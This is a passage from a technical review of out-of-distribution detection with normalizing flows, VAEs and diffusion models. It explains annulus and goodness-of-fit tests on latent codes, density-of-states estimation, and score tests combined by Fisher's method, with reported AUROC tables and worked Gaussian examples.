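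where δ_z and δ_x are the rounding errors in the two directions and Lip(f⁻¹) is the largest factor by which the inverse map stretches small distances near the code. Osada and colleagues expect this factor to be large for OOD inputs. They assume that ordinary images lie on a thin surface in the space of all images, and that the density changes abruptly just off it, which forces the flow to stretch space there.

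They then add a penalty for atypical codes. Before mapping a code back, they move it towards the shell by a distance of

λ ( (‖z‖ − √d) / √d )².

With λ = 50, the value used for CIFAR-10, a code one unit from the shell moves by only 0.016. A code of length 63.9, the median for images from one strong adversarial attack, moves by about 1.2, which greatly increases its reconstruction error. The table gives AUROCs on single images.

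| Glow trained on | OOD inputs | Annulus test | Reconstruction error | Error with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.849 | 0.925 | 0.936 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner examples | 0.511 | 0.961 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-10 | Average of 11 sets | 0.795 | 0.949 | 0.963 |
| TinyImageNet | CelebA | 0.975 | 0.467 | 0.956 |
| TinyImageNet | Carlini–Wagner examples | 0.519 | 0.924 | 0.924 |
| TinyImageNet | Average of 10 sets | 0.887 | 0.799 | 0.974 |

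Reconstruction error detects the adversarial images that the annulus test misses. Under the TinyImageNet model it misses the faces, which the annulus test detects. The combined score does well on both. The penalty can't help when a code already lies on the shell, and Osada and colleagues acknowledge that their method would have difficulty detecting an input that has a typical code and lies on the surface of ordinary images.

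The averages don't include SVHN, the standard hard case for a CIFAR-10 model. The scores partly measure rounding error, so it's unclear how well they would carry over to other hardware or software. Osada and colleagues chose λ empirically, using 50 for one dataset and 100 for the others. Someone without OOD examples would have little to guide that choice.

### Goodness-of-fit tests on one noise code

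The 2026 paper *The Signal in the Noise* treats the coordinates of a flow's latent code as independent draws. One draw from a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions is the same as 3,072 independent draws from a one-dimensional standard normal distribution, so one image provides a large sample. Bomatter and colleagues test this sample in two ways and call the method SITN.

The Anderson–Darling test checks whether the coordinates have a normal distribution. It sorts them from smallest to largest, z₍₁₎ to z₍d₎, and computes

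A = −d − Σ ((2i − 1)/d) [ ln Φ(z₍ᵢ₎) + ln(1 − Φ(z₍d+1−i₎)) ],

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. A wrong mean, variance or shape increases A. But A stays the same if someone shuffles the coordinates, so it can't detect a pattern in their order.

The other test looks for such patterns with a Fourier transform, which splits the code into waves of different frequencies. In white noise, the power at each frequency follows an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, so the ratio of the two is about 1. A repeating pattern concentrates power in a few frequencies and pushes the ratio well above 1. Multiplying the code by a constant changes A but not this ratio.

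SITN converts each of its two statistics to a quantile among held-out ordinary images and takes the larger quantile. If the statistics are independent, the larger quantile exceeds 0.99 for about 2% of ordinary images instead of 1%. Bomatter and colleagues therefore use half of the held-out data to calculate the quantiles and the other half to set the threshold for their maximum. They prove a bound on the false positive rate, but it is loose. With 5,000 held-out images and 95% confidence, it guarantees only that a detector set to flag 1% of ordinary images flags at most about 16%. In their experiment on CIFAR-10, the actual rates were close to the target rates.

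They trained one continuous flow on each of CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA, with all images at 32 × 32 pixels, and used the other two datasets as OOD inputs for each flow. These are the AUROCs on single images.

| Training data | OOD inputs | Low-likelihood rule | Typicality | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.671 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.986 |
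| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.986 |

SITN beats typicality on every pair, and by a wide margin where typicality is weakest, though its score of 0.671 for faces under the CIFAR-10 model is still poor. It also takes less computation, because it uses the latent code but not the likelihood.

Bomatter and colleagues also tested the CIFAR-10 model on CIFAR-10-C, a set of CIFAR-10 test images with 19 kinds of artificial damage. SITN averaged 0.85, compared with 0.69 for typicality and 0.59 for the low-likelihood rule. On JPEG compression, SITN scored 0.97, while typicality scored 0.44, slightly worse than guessing. SITN did worst on contrast changes, scoring 0.60 to typicality's 0.69. Of SITN's two parts, the Anderson–Darling test responded more to brightness changes, and the frequency test responded more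 to motion blur and pixelation.

The tests detect structure that is visible in the latent noise. OOD images that the frequency test flagged had checkerboard-like patterns in their noise. Images that the Anderson–Darling test flagged had large areas of constant background, which appeared as flat patches in the noise. These patches occurred for CIFAR-10 photographs as well as house numbers, so some ordinary images with plain backgrounds receive the highest anomaly scores. Bomatter and colleagues suspect the network's architecture is responsible.

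These visible traces matter because the model's distribution alone doesn't determine what an OOD code looks like. Suppose someone applies the same random rotation to every code the flow produces. Gaussian noise stays Gaussian under rotation, so every image keeps the same likelihood and the same ‖z‖. But the rotation would almost certainly turn a checkerboard code with norm √d into one that passes both SITN tests. The method therefore depends on real networks' tendency to preserve some of an image's layout in its code.

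### Training data in noise space

All these tests assume that the model turns ordinary data into something close to Gaussian noise. This is true of samples that a flow generates, because each begins as a draw from the Gaussian, but it is true of training images only to the extent that the flow has learned their distribution. Wang and colleagues warn that learning it accurately enough may be much harder than generating convincing pictures, and that this may be why the annulus test failed.

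The evidence on how well flows meet this requirement is mixed. Zhang and colleagues tested the codes of training datasets under four Glow models for normality and found no significant departure, with p-values from 0.61 to 0.95. But any Gaussian would pass this test, including one with the wrong mean or covariance. Osada and colleagues found that the lengths of ordinary codes peaked close to √d for CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, and slightly above it for full-size ImageNet photographs. A slight shift can matter, because the length of a standard Gaussian vector has a standard deviation of only about 0.7 in high dimensions.

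The annulus test is especially sensitive to such shifts because it measures deviations from √d, the value for the model's own samples. As with the sample-based reference for the typicality test, a misplaced centre widens the threshold and reduces power. This may have contributed to the 0% detection rate on MNIST, which was below the 3% false positive rate on ordinary clothing. Using the average of ‖z‖² over the training data as the reference would correct the centre.

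## How does density-of-states estimation judge several statistics at once?

Density-of-states estimation (DoSE), which Morningstar and colleagues proposed in 2020, computes several summary statistics for an input, estimates how common each value is among the training data, and flags inputs whose values are rare. For a flow, it keeps the latent term and the volume term separate, whereas the typicality test adds them into a single log-likelihood and the annulus test drops the volume term. DoSE works on single inputs and needs no class labels or OOD examples.

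### The density of states

In statistical physics, the chance of finding a system at a given energy depends on how probable each configuration with that energy is and on how many such configurations exist. The density of states gives their number. For a statistic T, it is

g(t) = ∫ δ(T(x) − t) dx,

where the delta function δ picks out the inputs x for which T(x) equals t.

The standard Gaussian in d dimensions has a simple formula for both factors. Let v = ‖x‖²/2, which is the negative log-density apart from a constant. Across samples, v has the distribution

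f(v) = e^(−v) · v^(d/2 − 1) / Γ(d/2),

where Γ(d/2) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. The factor e^(−v) is the falling density of each point, and v^(d/2 − 1) is the growing number of points at that level. For d = 3,072, the product peaks at v = 1,535 and is zero at the centre, where v = 0. Morningstar and colleagues call the quantity they estimate the "probability of the model probability".

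The name DoSE is slightly inaccurate. The method estimates f, which combines both factors, because we can measure from training data how often each value occurs, but not how many possible images would have it.

The same reasoning works for any statistic. Morningstar and colleagues drew 100,000 samples from a 100-dimensional Gaussian and compared them with its centre. The centre stands out by its distance from the origin and by its largest coordinate, which is 0 instead of the usual 2.5 or so. But its first coordinate is also 0, the most common value for that coordinate, so a user who measured only the first coordinate would consider the centre ordinary.

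DoSE and the typicality test can give different results even when DoSE uses only the log-likelihood. Suppose half the training images have log-likelihoods near −6,000 nats and half near −8,000, with a standard deviation of 200 in each group. An input at −7,000 exactly matches the training average, so the typicality test gives it the lowest possible anomaly score. DoSE gives it a high score because almost no training image has a value near −7,000.

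### From a trained model to a threshold

The procedure has six steps:

1. Train a generative model on part of the training data and hold back the rest as a validation set. Morningstar and colleagues held back 10%.
2. Compute the chosen summary statistics for every training example.
3. Fit a density estimator to these values.
4. Use the estimator to score the training and validation examples.
5. Check that the two sets of scores agree.
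6. Decide how many validation examples the detector may flag, and set the threshold to match.

The simpler version uses a kernel density estimate (KDE) for each statistic. A KDE places a narrow bell curve on every training value tᵢ and averages the curves:

q(t) = (1/(n h)) Σ φ((t − tᵢ)/h).

Here φ is the standard normal density, n is the number of training examples and h is the width of each curve. Morningstar and colleagues used the default in the SciPy software library, which sets h to the standard deviation of the statistic times n^(−1/5). With 50,000 examples, that is about 0.11 standard deviations. The score of an input is the sum of the log-densities over all the statistics,

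score(x) = Σⱼ log qⱼ(Tⱼ(x)),

and a low score counts as anomalous.

One formula in their appendix adds the densities instead of their logarithms. This would make a different detector, because an input with an extremely unusual value on one statistic would lose only that statistic's contribution and could still score well on the others. Their main text adds logarithms, as does the later implementation by Bomatter and colleagues. To save computation, Bomatter and colleagues also fitted each KDE to a random 10,000 training examples, and found that this hardly changed the results.

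Step 5 checks for memorisation of the training data, which makes new ordinary inputs look rare. Morningstar and colleagues measured it with the expected calibration error, which here measures how much the scores of held-out examples differ from those of training examples. Both Glow and the VAE memorised heavily at first. To reduce this, they penalised large network weights in Glow. For the VAE, they began training with the term that keeps its codes close to their prior distribution multiplied by 100, and halved that multiplier every three passes through the data. The error then fell to around 1% for most models. Bomatter and Gouk avoid the mismatch between training and held-out scores by fitting the KDEs to validation data instead.

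### Three statistics for Glow and five for a VAE

Glow offers few quantities to choose from. Morningstar and colleagues used

- the log-likelihood, log p(x)
- the latent term, log p(z)
- the volume term, log |det ∂f/∂x|.

A VAE offers more. Its encoder network turns an image into a distribution over codes, called the posterior, and its decoder turns codes back into images. The prior is the distribution of codes before the model has seen any image. The five statistics for the VAE are

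- the cross-entropy between posterior and prior, which is high when the image's codes are unusual
- the entropy of the posterior, which measures how uncertain the encoder is about the code
- the KL divergence from posterior to prior, also called the rate
- the average log-probability of the image given codes from its posterior, called the distortion, which measures how well the model reconstructs the image
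- an estimate of the log-likelihood from 16 sampled codes.

Several of these statistics need random samples, so two evaluations of the same image could give different scores. Morningstar and colleagues avoided this by deriving the random seed from the image.

Which statistic is informative depends on the training data. Histograms in the density-of-states paper show that the log-likelihood separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones well for a VAE trained on MNIST digits. For a VAE trained on FashionMNIST clothing, the log-likelihoods of the two groups often overlap, and the rate works better. Someone without OOD examples can't know in advance which statistic will work better.

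### When two deviations cancel

In an invented example, a flow's latent term has a mean of −4,400 nats and its volume term has a mean of −2,600 nats. The two terms vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 600 nats. The mean log-likelihood is then −7,000 nats.

| | Ordinary mean | One unfamiliar input | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent term | −4,400 | −2,000 | 4 standard deviations high |
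| Volume term | −2,600 | −5,000 | 4 standard deviations low |
| Log-likelihood | −7,000 | −7,000 | none |

The typicality test can't flag this input at any threshold. Yet if the terms are normally distributed, only about one ordinary input in 16,000 lies at least four standard deviations from the mean on each term considered separately.

DoSE measures how rare the statistics are in combination. The log-density of a normal variable falls by z²/2 at z standard deviations from its peak, so the input, which is four standard deviations out on two statistics, loses 8 nats on each and 16 in total. Among ordinary inputs, the share that loses more than s nats on two independent normal terms is e^(−s). A threshold of 4.6 nats therefore gives a false positive rate of 1%, and only about one ordinary input in nine million loses more than 16. The third statistic, the log-likelihood, is exactly average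 for this input and adds no loss. Including it raises the 1% threshold to about 5.7 nats, still far below 16, so DoSE flags the input.

On a plot of the latent term against the volume term, all points with the same log-likelihood lie on a line of slope −1. The low-likelihood rule accepts every point on one side of such a line, and the typicality test accepts the strip between two of them. DoSE accepts a bounded region around the training data, so it can reject a point that is inside the strip but far from the data.

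Morningstar and colleagues found this arrangement in a Glow model trained on CelebA faces. CIFAR-10 photographs fall mostly inside the strip, but their values on the two separate terms are visibly shifted from those of the faces. In this case the model did contain information that distinguished the two sets, and the test lost it by adding the terms together. Nalisnick and colleagues had instead attributed the overlap in likelihoods to a fundamental limitation of deep generative models.

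### What correlation does to the product

Adding log-densities is the same as multiplying densities. The product equals the joint density only if the statistics are independent, and they rarely are. Glow's statistics can't be independent, because the log-likelihood is the exact sum of the other two statistics.

The effect is easiest to see with just the latent and volume terms. If they are jointly normal with correlation ρ, an input two standard deviations above the mean on one and two below on the other has a log-density 4/(1 − ρ) nats below the peak under the joint density, but 4 nats below under the product of the separate densities, regardless of ρ.

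| Correlation ρ | Loss under the product | Product's 1% threshold | Loss under the joint density | Joint density's 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 4 | 6.1 | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| 0 | 4 | 4.6 | 4 | 4.6 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 6.1 | 20 | 4.6 |

When the terms usually rise and fall together (ρ = 0.8), the product accepts an input with one high term and one low term, although only about one ordinary input in 485 million is as rare under the joint density. When the terms usually move in opposite directions (ρ = −0.8), the same input is unremarkable, and the product accepts it again. But if both deviations grow to 2.5 standard deviations with this negative correlation, the product flags the input, although about 3% of ordinary inputs are at least as rare under the joint density.

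Setting the threshold from the scores of held-out data keeps the false positive rate at 1% in all three cases. Correlation between the statistics instead reduces the detector's power, because its false alarms fall on the wrong inputs. Methods that multiply p-values as if they were independent have the same problem.

Including the log-likelihood as a third statistic also changes which deviations lower the score most. If the two terms that sum to the log-likelihood are independent, an input four standard deviations low on both loses 16 nats on the separate terms and another 16 on their sum. An input four standard deviations low on one term and four high on the other is equally rare, but it loses only the 16 nats on the separate terms because its deviations cancel in the sum.

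### Density estimates or a one-class support vector machine

The second version of DoSE evaluates the statistics jointly. It first whitens them, rotating and rescaling them so that they are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. It then fits a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which learns a boundary around most of the training points. With the usual kernel, the SVM's score is a weighted sum of bell curves centred on training points at or beyond the boundary, so it resembles a joint density estimate built from only those points.

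Morningstar and colleagues used scikit-learn's default settings, which allow up to about half of the training points to fall outside the boundary. The boundary is therefore not a useful threshold, and the user has to set one on held-out scores, as with the KDE. Glow's three statistics vary in only two independent directions, so the third whitened direction contains only rounding error, and the user can drop it.

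The KDE version's score is a sum with one term per statistic, so the user can see which statistic made an input look anomalous. One drawback is that a KDE can fall too steeply beyond the range of the training data, which lets a single extreme statistic outweigh everything else in the sum. For example, if a statistic is normally distributed and there are 50,000 training values, the largest lies a little over four standard deviations above the mean. At six standard deviations, the log density of the normal distribution is 18 nats below its peak, but that of the KDE is well over 100 nats below, because the nearest of its narrow bell curves is so far away.

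A density estimate also treats rare values on both sides as suspicious, which is unnecessary when only high or only low values suggest an anomaly. SITN, which tests a flow's latent code for normality and for repeating patterns, has two statistics for which only high values suggest an anomaly. When Bomatter and colleagues combined these two with KDEs instead of taking the larger quantile, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 fell from 0.946 to 0.915 against SVHN and from 0.671 to 0.615 against CelebA. But taking the larger quantile can't replace the KDEs in DoSE, because a log-likelihood can be anomalous by being too high or too low.

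KDEs are still used for this purpose. *SCOPED* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) fits one to a statistic computed from a diffusion model.

### A bound on false alarms

Morningstar and colleagues motivate DoSE with their theorem on how often ordinary batches fall outside a margin ε around the entropy. It holds for any density q over inputs. To prove it, let Y be the average negative log-likelihood under q of M independent inputs from P, minus the entropy H(P). Markov's inequality, applied to Y², gives

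Pr( |Y| ≥ ε ) ≤ E[Y²] / ε² = ( KL(P‖q)² + Var[log q(x)]/M ) / ε².

The second step holds because the mean of a square is the square of the mean plus the variance. The mean of Y is KL(P‖q), the cross-entropy of P under q minus the entropy of P. The variance of Y is Var[log q(x)]/M because the inputs are independent.

The theorem bounds only the false positive rate, which is how often inputs from P fall outside the margin. A small bound therefore doesn't guarantee any power to detect inputs from other sources. If q and P are both uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, as in the earlier example, the bound is zero, yet a batch of numbers between 0.50 and 0.51 still passes.

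The bound is also too loose to set a threshold. For single inputs, a guarantee of 1% requires a margin of at least ten standard deviations, even when the divergence is zero. By the earlier estimate, the log-likelihoods of CIFAR-10 photographs under Glow have a standard deviation of roughly 1,060 nats, so the margin would be about 10,600 nats. Their average negative log-likelihood is only about 7,200 nats, so the test would essentially never flag an input for being too likely.

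Morningstar and colleagues hoped to use the bound to choose between statistics. For M = 1, its numerator equals the average of (−log q(x) − H(P))² over ordinary inputs, which a user can estimate from held-out data after substituting a guess for the unknown entropy. Several statistics gave indistinguishable values, so the bound couldn't identify the best one, and the researchers combined several instead. The theorem also differs from the method in that its q is a density over images, whereas DoSE's densities are over the values of statistics. The theorem explains why a maximum-likelihood model can be a poor test of single inputs, but it doesn't establish that DoSE is a better one.

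### Results in 2020

The experiments used Glow for colour images and VAEs for greyscale ones. The table gives AUROCs on single inputs, with the typicality test for comparison.

| Model and training data | OOD inputs | Typicality | DoSE with KDEs | DoSE with SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.634 | 0.861 | 0.949 |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.870 | 0.973 | 0.955 |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.848 | 0.976 | 0.995 |
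| Glow, CIFAR-10 | ImageNet (32 × 32) | 0.754 | 0.914 | 0.930 |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.548 | 0.569 | 0.571 |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 upside down | 0.501 | 0.533 | 0.523 |
| Glow, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.970 | 0.988 | 0.962 |
| VAE, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.901 | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| VAE, MNIST | Mirrored digits | 0.776 | 0.760 | 0.812 |

The largest gain is on CIFAR-10 photographs under the CelebA model, where the two parts of the log-likelihood show a difference that the log-likelihood itself doesn't. The SVM does better than the KDEs here, as one would expect if the statistics are correlated, though the table doesn't isolate that cause. The KDEs do better on the two pairs involving SVHN. Overall, the SVM and KDE versions tie, each with an average rank of 1.2 against the competing methods, compared with 2.7 for typicality.

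On CIFAR-100, DoSE is barely better than guessing. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same larger collection, 80 Million Tiny Images, and differ only in which objects the photographs show. DoSE is also barely better than guessing on photographs turned upside down, which contain exactly the same pixel values as the originals. Glow's three statistics seem to respond to the general look of an image and hardly at all to its content.

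The low-likelihood rule still outperforms DoSE in a few cases. It scores 0.990 on CIFAR-10 under the SVHN model, just above DoSE, and 0.839 on mirrored digits, clearly above both versions of DoSE. No detector could be perfect on mirrored digits, since a mirrored 0 or 8 is usually an acceptable 0 or 8.

Morningstar and colleagues report results for VAEs whose codes have only two dimensions. They also tried larger codes, which gave higher likelihoods. With these, DoSE's results stayed similar, while those of the competing methods became substantially worse.

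### Useless and misleading statistics

A user who can't tell which statistics are informative will naturally include many. Morningstar and colleagues tested how much uninformative statistics hurt detection, using the VAE trained on FashionMNIST with MNIST digits as the OOD inputs. They added artificial statistics that had the same standard normal distribution for clothing and digits. Adding 10,000 of these lowered the AUROC by only about 1%, and adding 300,000 lowered it by only 0.04.

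They then added misleading statistics, which gave every digit the most typical value possible. These reduced performance more. About 100 of them noticeably lowered the AUROC of the KDE version, and about 20 did the same for the SVM version. DoSE fell below the competing methods at roughly 300. Morningstar and colleagues concluded that users may not need to choose their statistics very carefully.

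That conclusion probably depends on how easy this pair is to separate. The log-density of a useless standard normal statistic has a standard deviation of about 0.7 nats, so 10,000 of them add noise of about 71 nats to every score, and 300,000 add about 390. The AUROC could stay high despite that much noise only if most digits scored hundreds of nats below the clothing. Gaps of that size are plausible for values outside the training range, where a KDE falls steeply, but a pair with smaller gaps would tolerate less noise.

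CIFAR-100 leaves almost no room for useless statistics. If Glow's statistics were roughly normal, an AUROC of 0.569 would correspond to a gap of about 0.4 nats between the average scores of the two sets. Adding just ten useless statistics would then reduce the AUROC to about 0.54.

### The same recipe on newer flows

In 2026, Bomatter and colleagues applied the KDE version to continuous flows, using the same three statistics. In these flows, the volume term is an integral along the path from image to noise. The AUROCs were mostly much lower than those reported in 2020.

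| Training data | OOD inputs | DoSE on Glow, 2020 | DoSE on a continuous flow, 2026 | Typicality on the same continuous flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.973 | 0.802 | 0.790 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.976 | 0.432 | 0.421 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.988 | 0.984 | 0.954 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.861 | 0.717 | 0.688 |

Image resizing may again explain some of the drop on the pairs with faces, but not the drop on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, because images in both sets are originally 32 × 32 pixels. DoSE hardly improves on typicality on that pair, so the separate terms of this flow must add little information to their sum.

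DoSE detected artificial damage to CIFAR-10 photographs better than typicality did, with an average AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.69. For Gaussian blur, the scores were 0.82 and 0.68. On brain recordings, Bomatter and Gouk found that the two methods performed similarly for most kinds of damage.

DoSE also kept part of the likelihood's bias towards complexity. In the test on SVHN, the images it rated most anomalous were ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, some of which had the highest likelihoods in the comparison. A KDE of the log-likelihood is low at both ends of the range, so an unusually plain photograph scores poorly on that statistic even when it belongs to the training distribution.

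Two flows that represent exactly the same distribution can still give DoSE different statistics for the same image, because the density p(x) fixes the image's log-likelihood but not how it divides into a latent term and a volume term. Suppose a flow is given an extra final layer that maps Gaussian noise to Gaussian noise but moves individual codes nearer to the origin or further from it. The distribution of the model's samples stays the same, and so does log p(x), so any change in the latent term must be offset by an equal and opposite change in the volume term. DoSE may therefore detect a difference with one flow that it misses with the other.

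## What is gained by combining separate tests or using statistics from diffusion models?

DoSE takes its statistics from one kind of model, such as a flow or a VAE. Bergamin and colleagues wanted a method that works with any generative model that has gradients. They combined the typicality test with Rao's score test, a classical test from 1948. They used two tests because no single statistic is best against every alternative, which Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath proved in 2021.

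### A test on the gradient of the weights

In statistics, the score is the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the model's parameters, which for a neural network are its weights. It gives the direction in which a training step would move the weights to make the new inputs more likely. After maximum-likelihood training has converged, these gradients average to about zero over the training data. A large gradient for a new batch means that different weights would fit the batch better. Rao's statistic measures the size of this gradient:

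S = gᵀ I⁻¹ g, with g = ∇_θ log p(x₁, …, x_M).

Here θ stands for the weights, and I is the Fisher information matrix, the covariance of the gradient for data drawn from the model. Dividing by this matrix puts all the weights on a common scale.

The likelihood-ratio and Wald tests check the same null hypothesis as Rao's test, but they require refitting the model to the new inputs. Bergamin and colleagues tried to approximate the refitted weights for the Wald test with a few training steps and found the result too unstable. Rao's test needs only one gradient at the existing weights. The full Fisher matrix is too large to store or invert, so they kept only its diagonal and estimated each entry as the average squared gradient over the training data. For a PixelCNN++ trained on SVHN, even this crude rescaling raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 images from 0.267, using the plain length of the gradient,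 to 0.954.

### What each test misses in the Gaussian case

Suppose ordinary data come from a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, and the model is a Gaussian whose only trainable parameter is its mean. The gradient for one input is then the input itself, and the two statistics for a batch of M are

S = ‖x₁ + … + x_M‖² / M and ε̂ = ½ | (‖x₁‖² + … + ‖x_M‖²)/M − d |.

The score test adds the inputs together before measuring the length of the sum, so it responds to their directions, which the typicality test ignores. For in-distribution data, the score statistic S has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √(2d). With d = 3,072 and M = 2, the thresholds for a 1% false positive rate are about 3,257 for S and 71 nats for the typicality statistic ε̂.

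| Batch of two | ε̂ in nats | S | Typicality test | Score test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same point twice, at distance √d | 0 | 6,144 | accept | reject |
| The origin twice | 1,536 | 0 | reject | accept |
| Two Gaussian draws with every coordinate made positive | ordinary | about 5,030 | accept | reject |
| Two points at distance √d along different axes | 0 | 3,072 | accept | accept |

Two copies of a point on the shell sum to a vector twice as long as the original, while two independent draws are almost at right angles, so their sum is only about √2 times as long as either one. The repeated point therefore lies 39 standard deviations above the mean of S. The gradient at the origin is zero, so the score test, which rejects only large values, does not reject the origin. A single copy of the origin gives the same two test results.

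The all-positive draws are an example from Bergamin and colleagues. Making a coordinate positive doesn't change its square, so the typicality test can't detect this, but the sum of two such draws is too long. Neither test rejects the pair in the last row, where each point has one coordinate of 55.4 and zeros elsewhere. Combining the tests therefore detects some of the inputs that the typicality test misses, but not all of them.

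### From two p-values to one

The two statistics have different scales, so Bergamin and colleagues convert each to a p-value, the share of held-out ordinary inputs with a value at least as large. Fisher's method then combines k p-values into

X² = −2 Σ ln pⱼ.

If the tests are independent and the input is ordinary, X² follows a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. For two tests, the combined p-value is p₁p₂(1 − ln(p₁p₂)).

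The harmonic mean of the p-values, which is 2p₁p₂/(p₁ + p₂) for two tests, is an alternative for dependent tests. Tippett's method, another classical option, uses only the smallest p-value and corrects it for the number of tests, k, giving 1 − (1 − p_min)ᵏ. The invented p-values below show how the three methods differ.

| p₁ | p₂ | Fisher | Harmonic mean | Tippett |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.017 | 0.050 | 0.098 |
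| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.031 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.007 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

Fisher's method gives the strongest evidence when both tests have moderately low p-values. The other two methods do better when one p-value is very low and the other is not. At a 1% false positive rate, if one test has a p-value of 1, Fisher's method flags the input only if the other test's p-value is about 0.0013 or lower.

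To check independence, Bergamin and colleagues measured the correlation between the two statistics on validation images for a PixelCNN++ trained on FashionMNIST, and found it was −0.014. But two statistics can be uncorrelated and still completely dependent. In the Gaussian case with M = 1, the score statistic is ‖x‖² and the typicality statistic is ½ | ‖x‖² − d |, so the first determines the second. Their correlation is still close to zero because ‖x‖² varies almost symmetrically around d. In this case, Fisher's formula would give a false positive rate of about 2.6% at a nominal 1%.

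Their histogram of X² for the same model is better evidence, because it matched the chi-squared curve. A user with another model can avoid the assumption by setting the threshold from X² values on held-out data.

### Results of the combination

The table gives AUROCs on single inputs. The last column uses DoSE's kernel density estimates to combine the same two statistics. RMSProp is the optimiser Bergamin and colleagues used to train these Glow models.

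| Model and training data | OOD inputs | Typicality | Score test | Fisher | DoSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.831 | 0.882 | 0.937 | 0.882 |
| Glow (RMSProp), FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.481 | 0.911 | 0.860 | 0.890 |
| PixelCNN++, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.650 | 0.707 | 0.730 | 0.724 |
| Glow (RMSProp), CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.865 | 0.794 | 0.868 | 0.851 |
| Glow (RMSProp), CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.551 | 0.580 | 0.584 | 0.584 |
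| PixelCNN++, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.959 | 0.954 | 0.991 | 0.982 |

Combining the typicality and score tests mostly protects against choosing a bad test. It improves detection with the Glow model on which typicality alone was no better than guessing, although the score test alone would have done better still. On CIFAR-100, combining them gains almost nothing because both tests are weak there.

Combining tests can also make detection worse if one of them is misleading. When Bergamin and colleagues replaced the network with a simple mixture of 100 Gaussians fitted to CIFAR-10, the score test's AUROC on SVHN was only 0.329, because the house numbers usually had smaller gradients than the photographs. Combining it with the typicality test by Fisher's method gave 0.590, below the 0.671 of typicality alone.

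They also ran DoSE with its original statistics on their own Glow and hierarchical VAE models. Fisher's method and DoSE each won four of the eight comparisons. With Glow, Fisher's method scored 0.861 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN and the original DoSE scored 0.782, but on FashionMNIST against MNIST, Fisher's method scored 0.884 and DoSE 0.957. The advantage of Fisher's method is therefore less its accuracy than its generality and its p-value.

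### Control of the false discovery rate

Bergamin and colleagues applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the combined p-values. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, they report that the procedure controlled the false discovery rate only for α above 0.2. At stricter settings it flagged only five images, all of them ordinary photographs wrongly identified as out-of-distribution.

Their plots are weaker evidence than they appear. According to the captions, the curves show the false positive rate, which is the probability that the method flags an ordinary image, and this can be below α even when the false discovery rate is above it. For example, if a test set contained equal numbers of ordinary and OOD images, a detector that flagged 5% of the ordinary images and 30% of the OOD images would have a false discovery rate of about 14%.

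### The gradient with respect to the input

The score test asks how the log-likelihood changes with the weights. A related statistic uses its change with the pixels. Grathwohl and colleagues proposed it in 2019 under the name approximate mass:

‖∂ log p(x)/∂x‖.

A high-density input lies in a region of little probability mass if the density falls steeply on all sides, as on a narrow spike. The gradient is large near such a spike, so a large gradient counts as anomalous.

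Approximate mass works for spikes in the density but not for broad peaks. For a standard Gaussian, the gradient of the log-density has length ‖x‖, which is about √d for ordinary samples and zero at the centre. The centre therefore gets the most ordinary score possible, even though this Gaussian is the usual example for motivating typicality. A two-sided version that also flagged unusually small gradients would detect the centre.

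In *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024) trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and tested it on the artificially damaged photographs of CIFAR-10-C. Approximate mass had an average AUROC of 0.416, which is worse than guessing, while the low-likelihood rule had 0.577. Approximate mass detected blur and colour changes fairly well but missed added noise. The low-likelihood rule showed the opposite pattern, because noise lowers an image's likelihood and blur raises it.

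Viviers and colleagues therefore standardised both quantities and added their absolute deviations:

| log p(x) − μ_L | / σ_L + | ‖∂ log p(x)/∂x‖ − μ_T | / σ_T,

where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations on the training data. The average rose to 0.693. It rose further, to 0.749, with a flow that models only the fine detail of an image given a blurred copy.

It's hard to say how much of this gain comes from the gradient. The first term of the sum is the typicality statistic at M = 1, and their main comparison doesn't include that term alone, since what they call "typicality" is approximate mass. Bomatter and colleagues measured an average of 0.69 on CIFAR-10-C for the ordinary typicality test with a continuous flow. If Glow behaves similarly, most of the improvement may come from making the likelihood test two-sided.

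### Why diffusion models need other statistics

A diffusion model is trained on images with Gaussian noise added at many levels, and learns to predict the noise or the clean image. From either prediction one can calculate ∇ log p_t(x), the gradient of the log-density of images at noise level t. Papers on diffusion models call this gradient the score too, although it is taken with respect to pixels instead of weights.

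The network thus provides the gradient of the log-likelihood cheaply but not the log-likelihood itself. To get a value, the user has to treat the model as a continuous flow that carries the image along a path to noise z, and compute

log p(x) = log p(z) + ∫ tr(∂f/∂x) dt,

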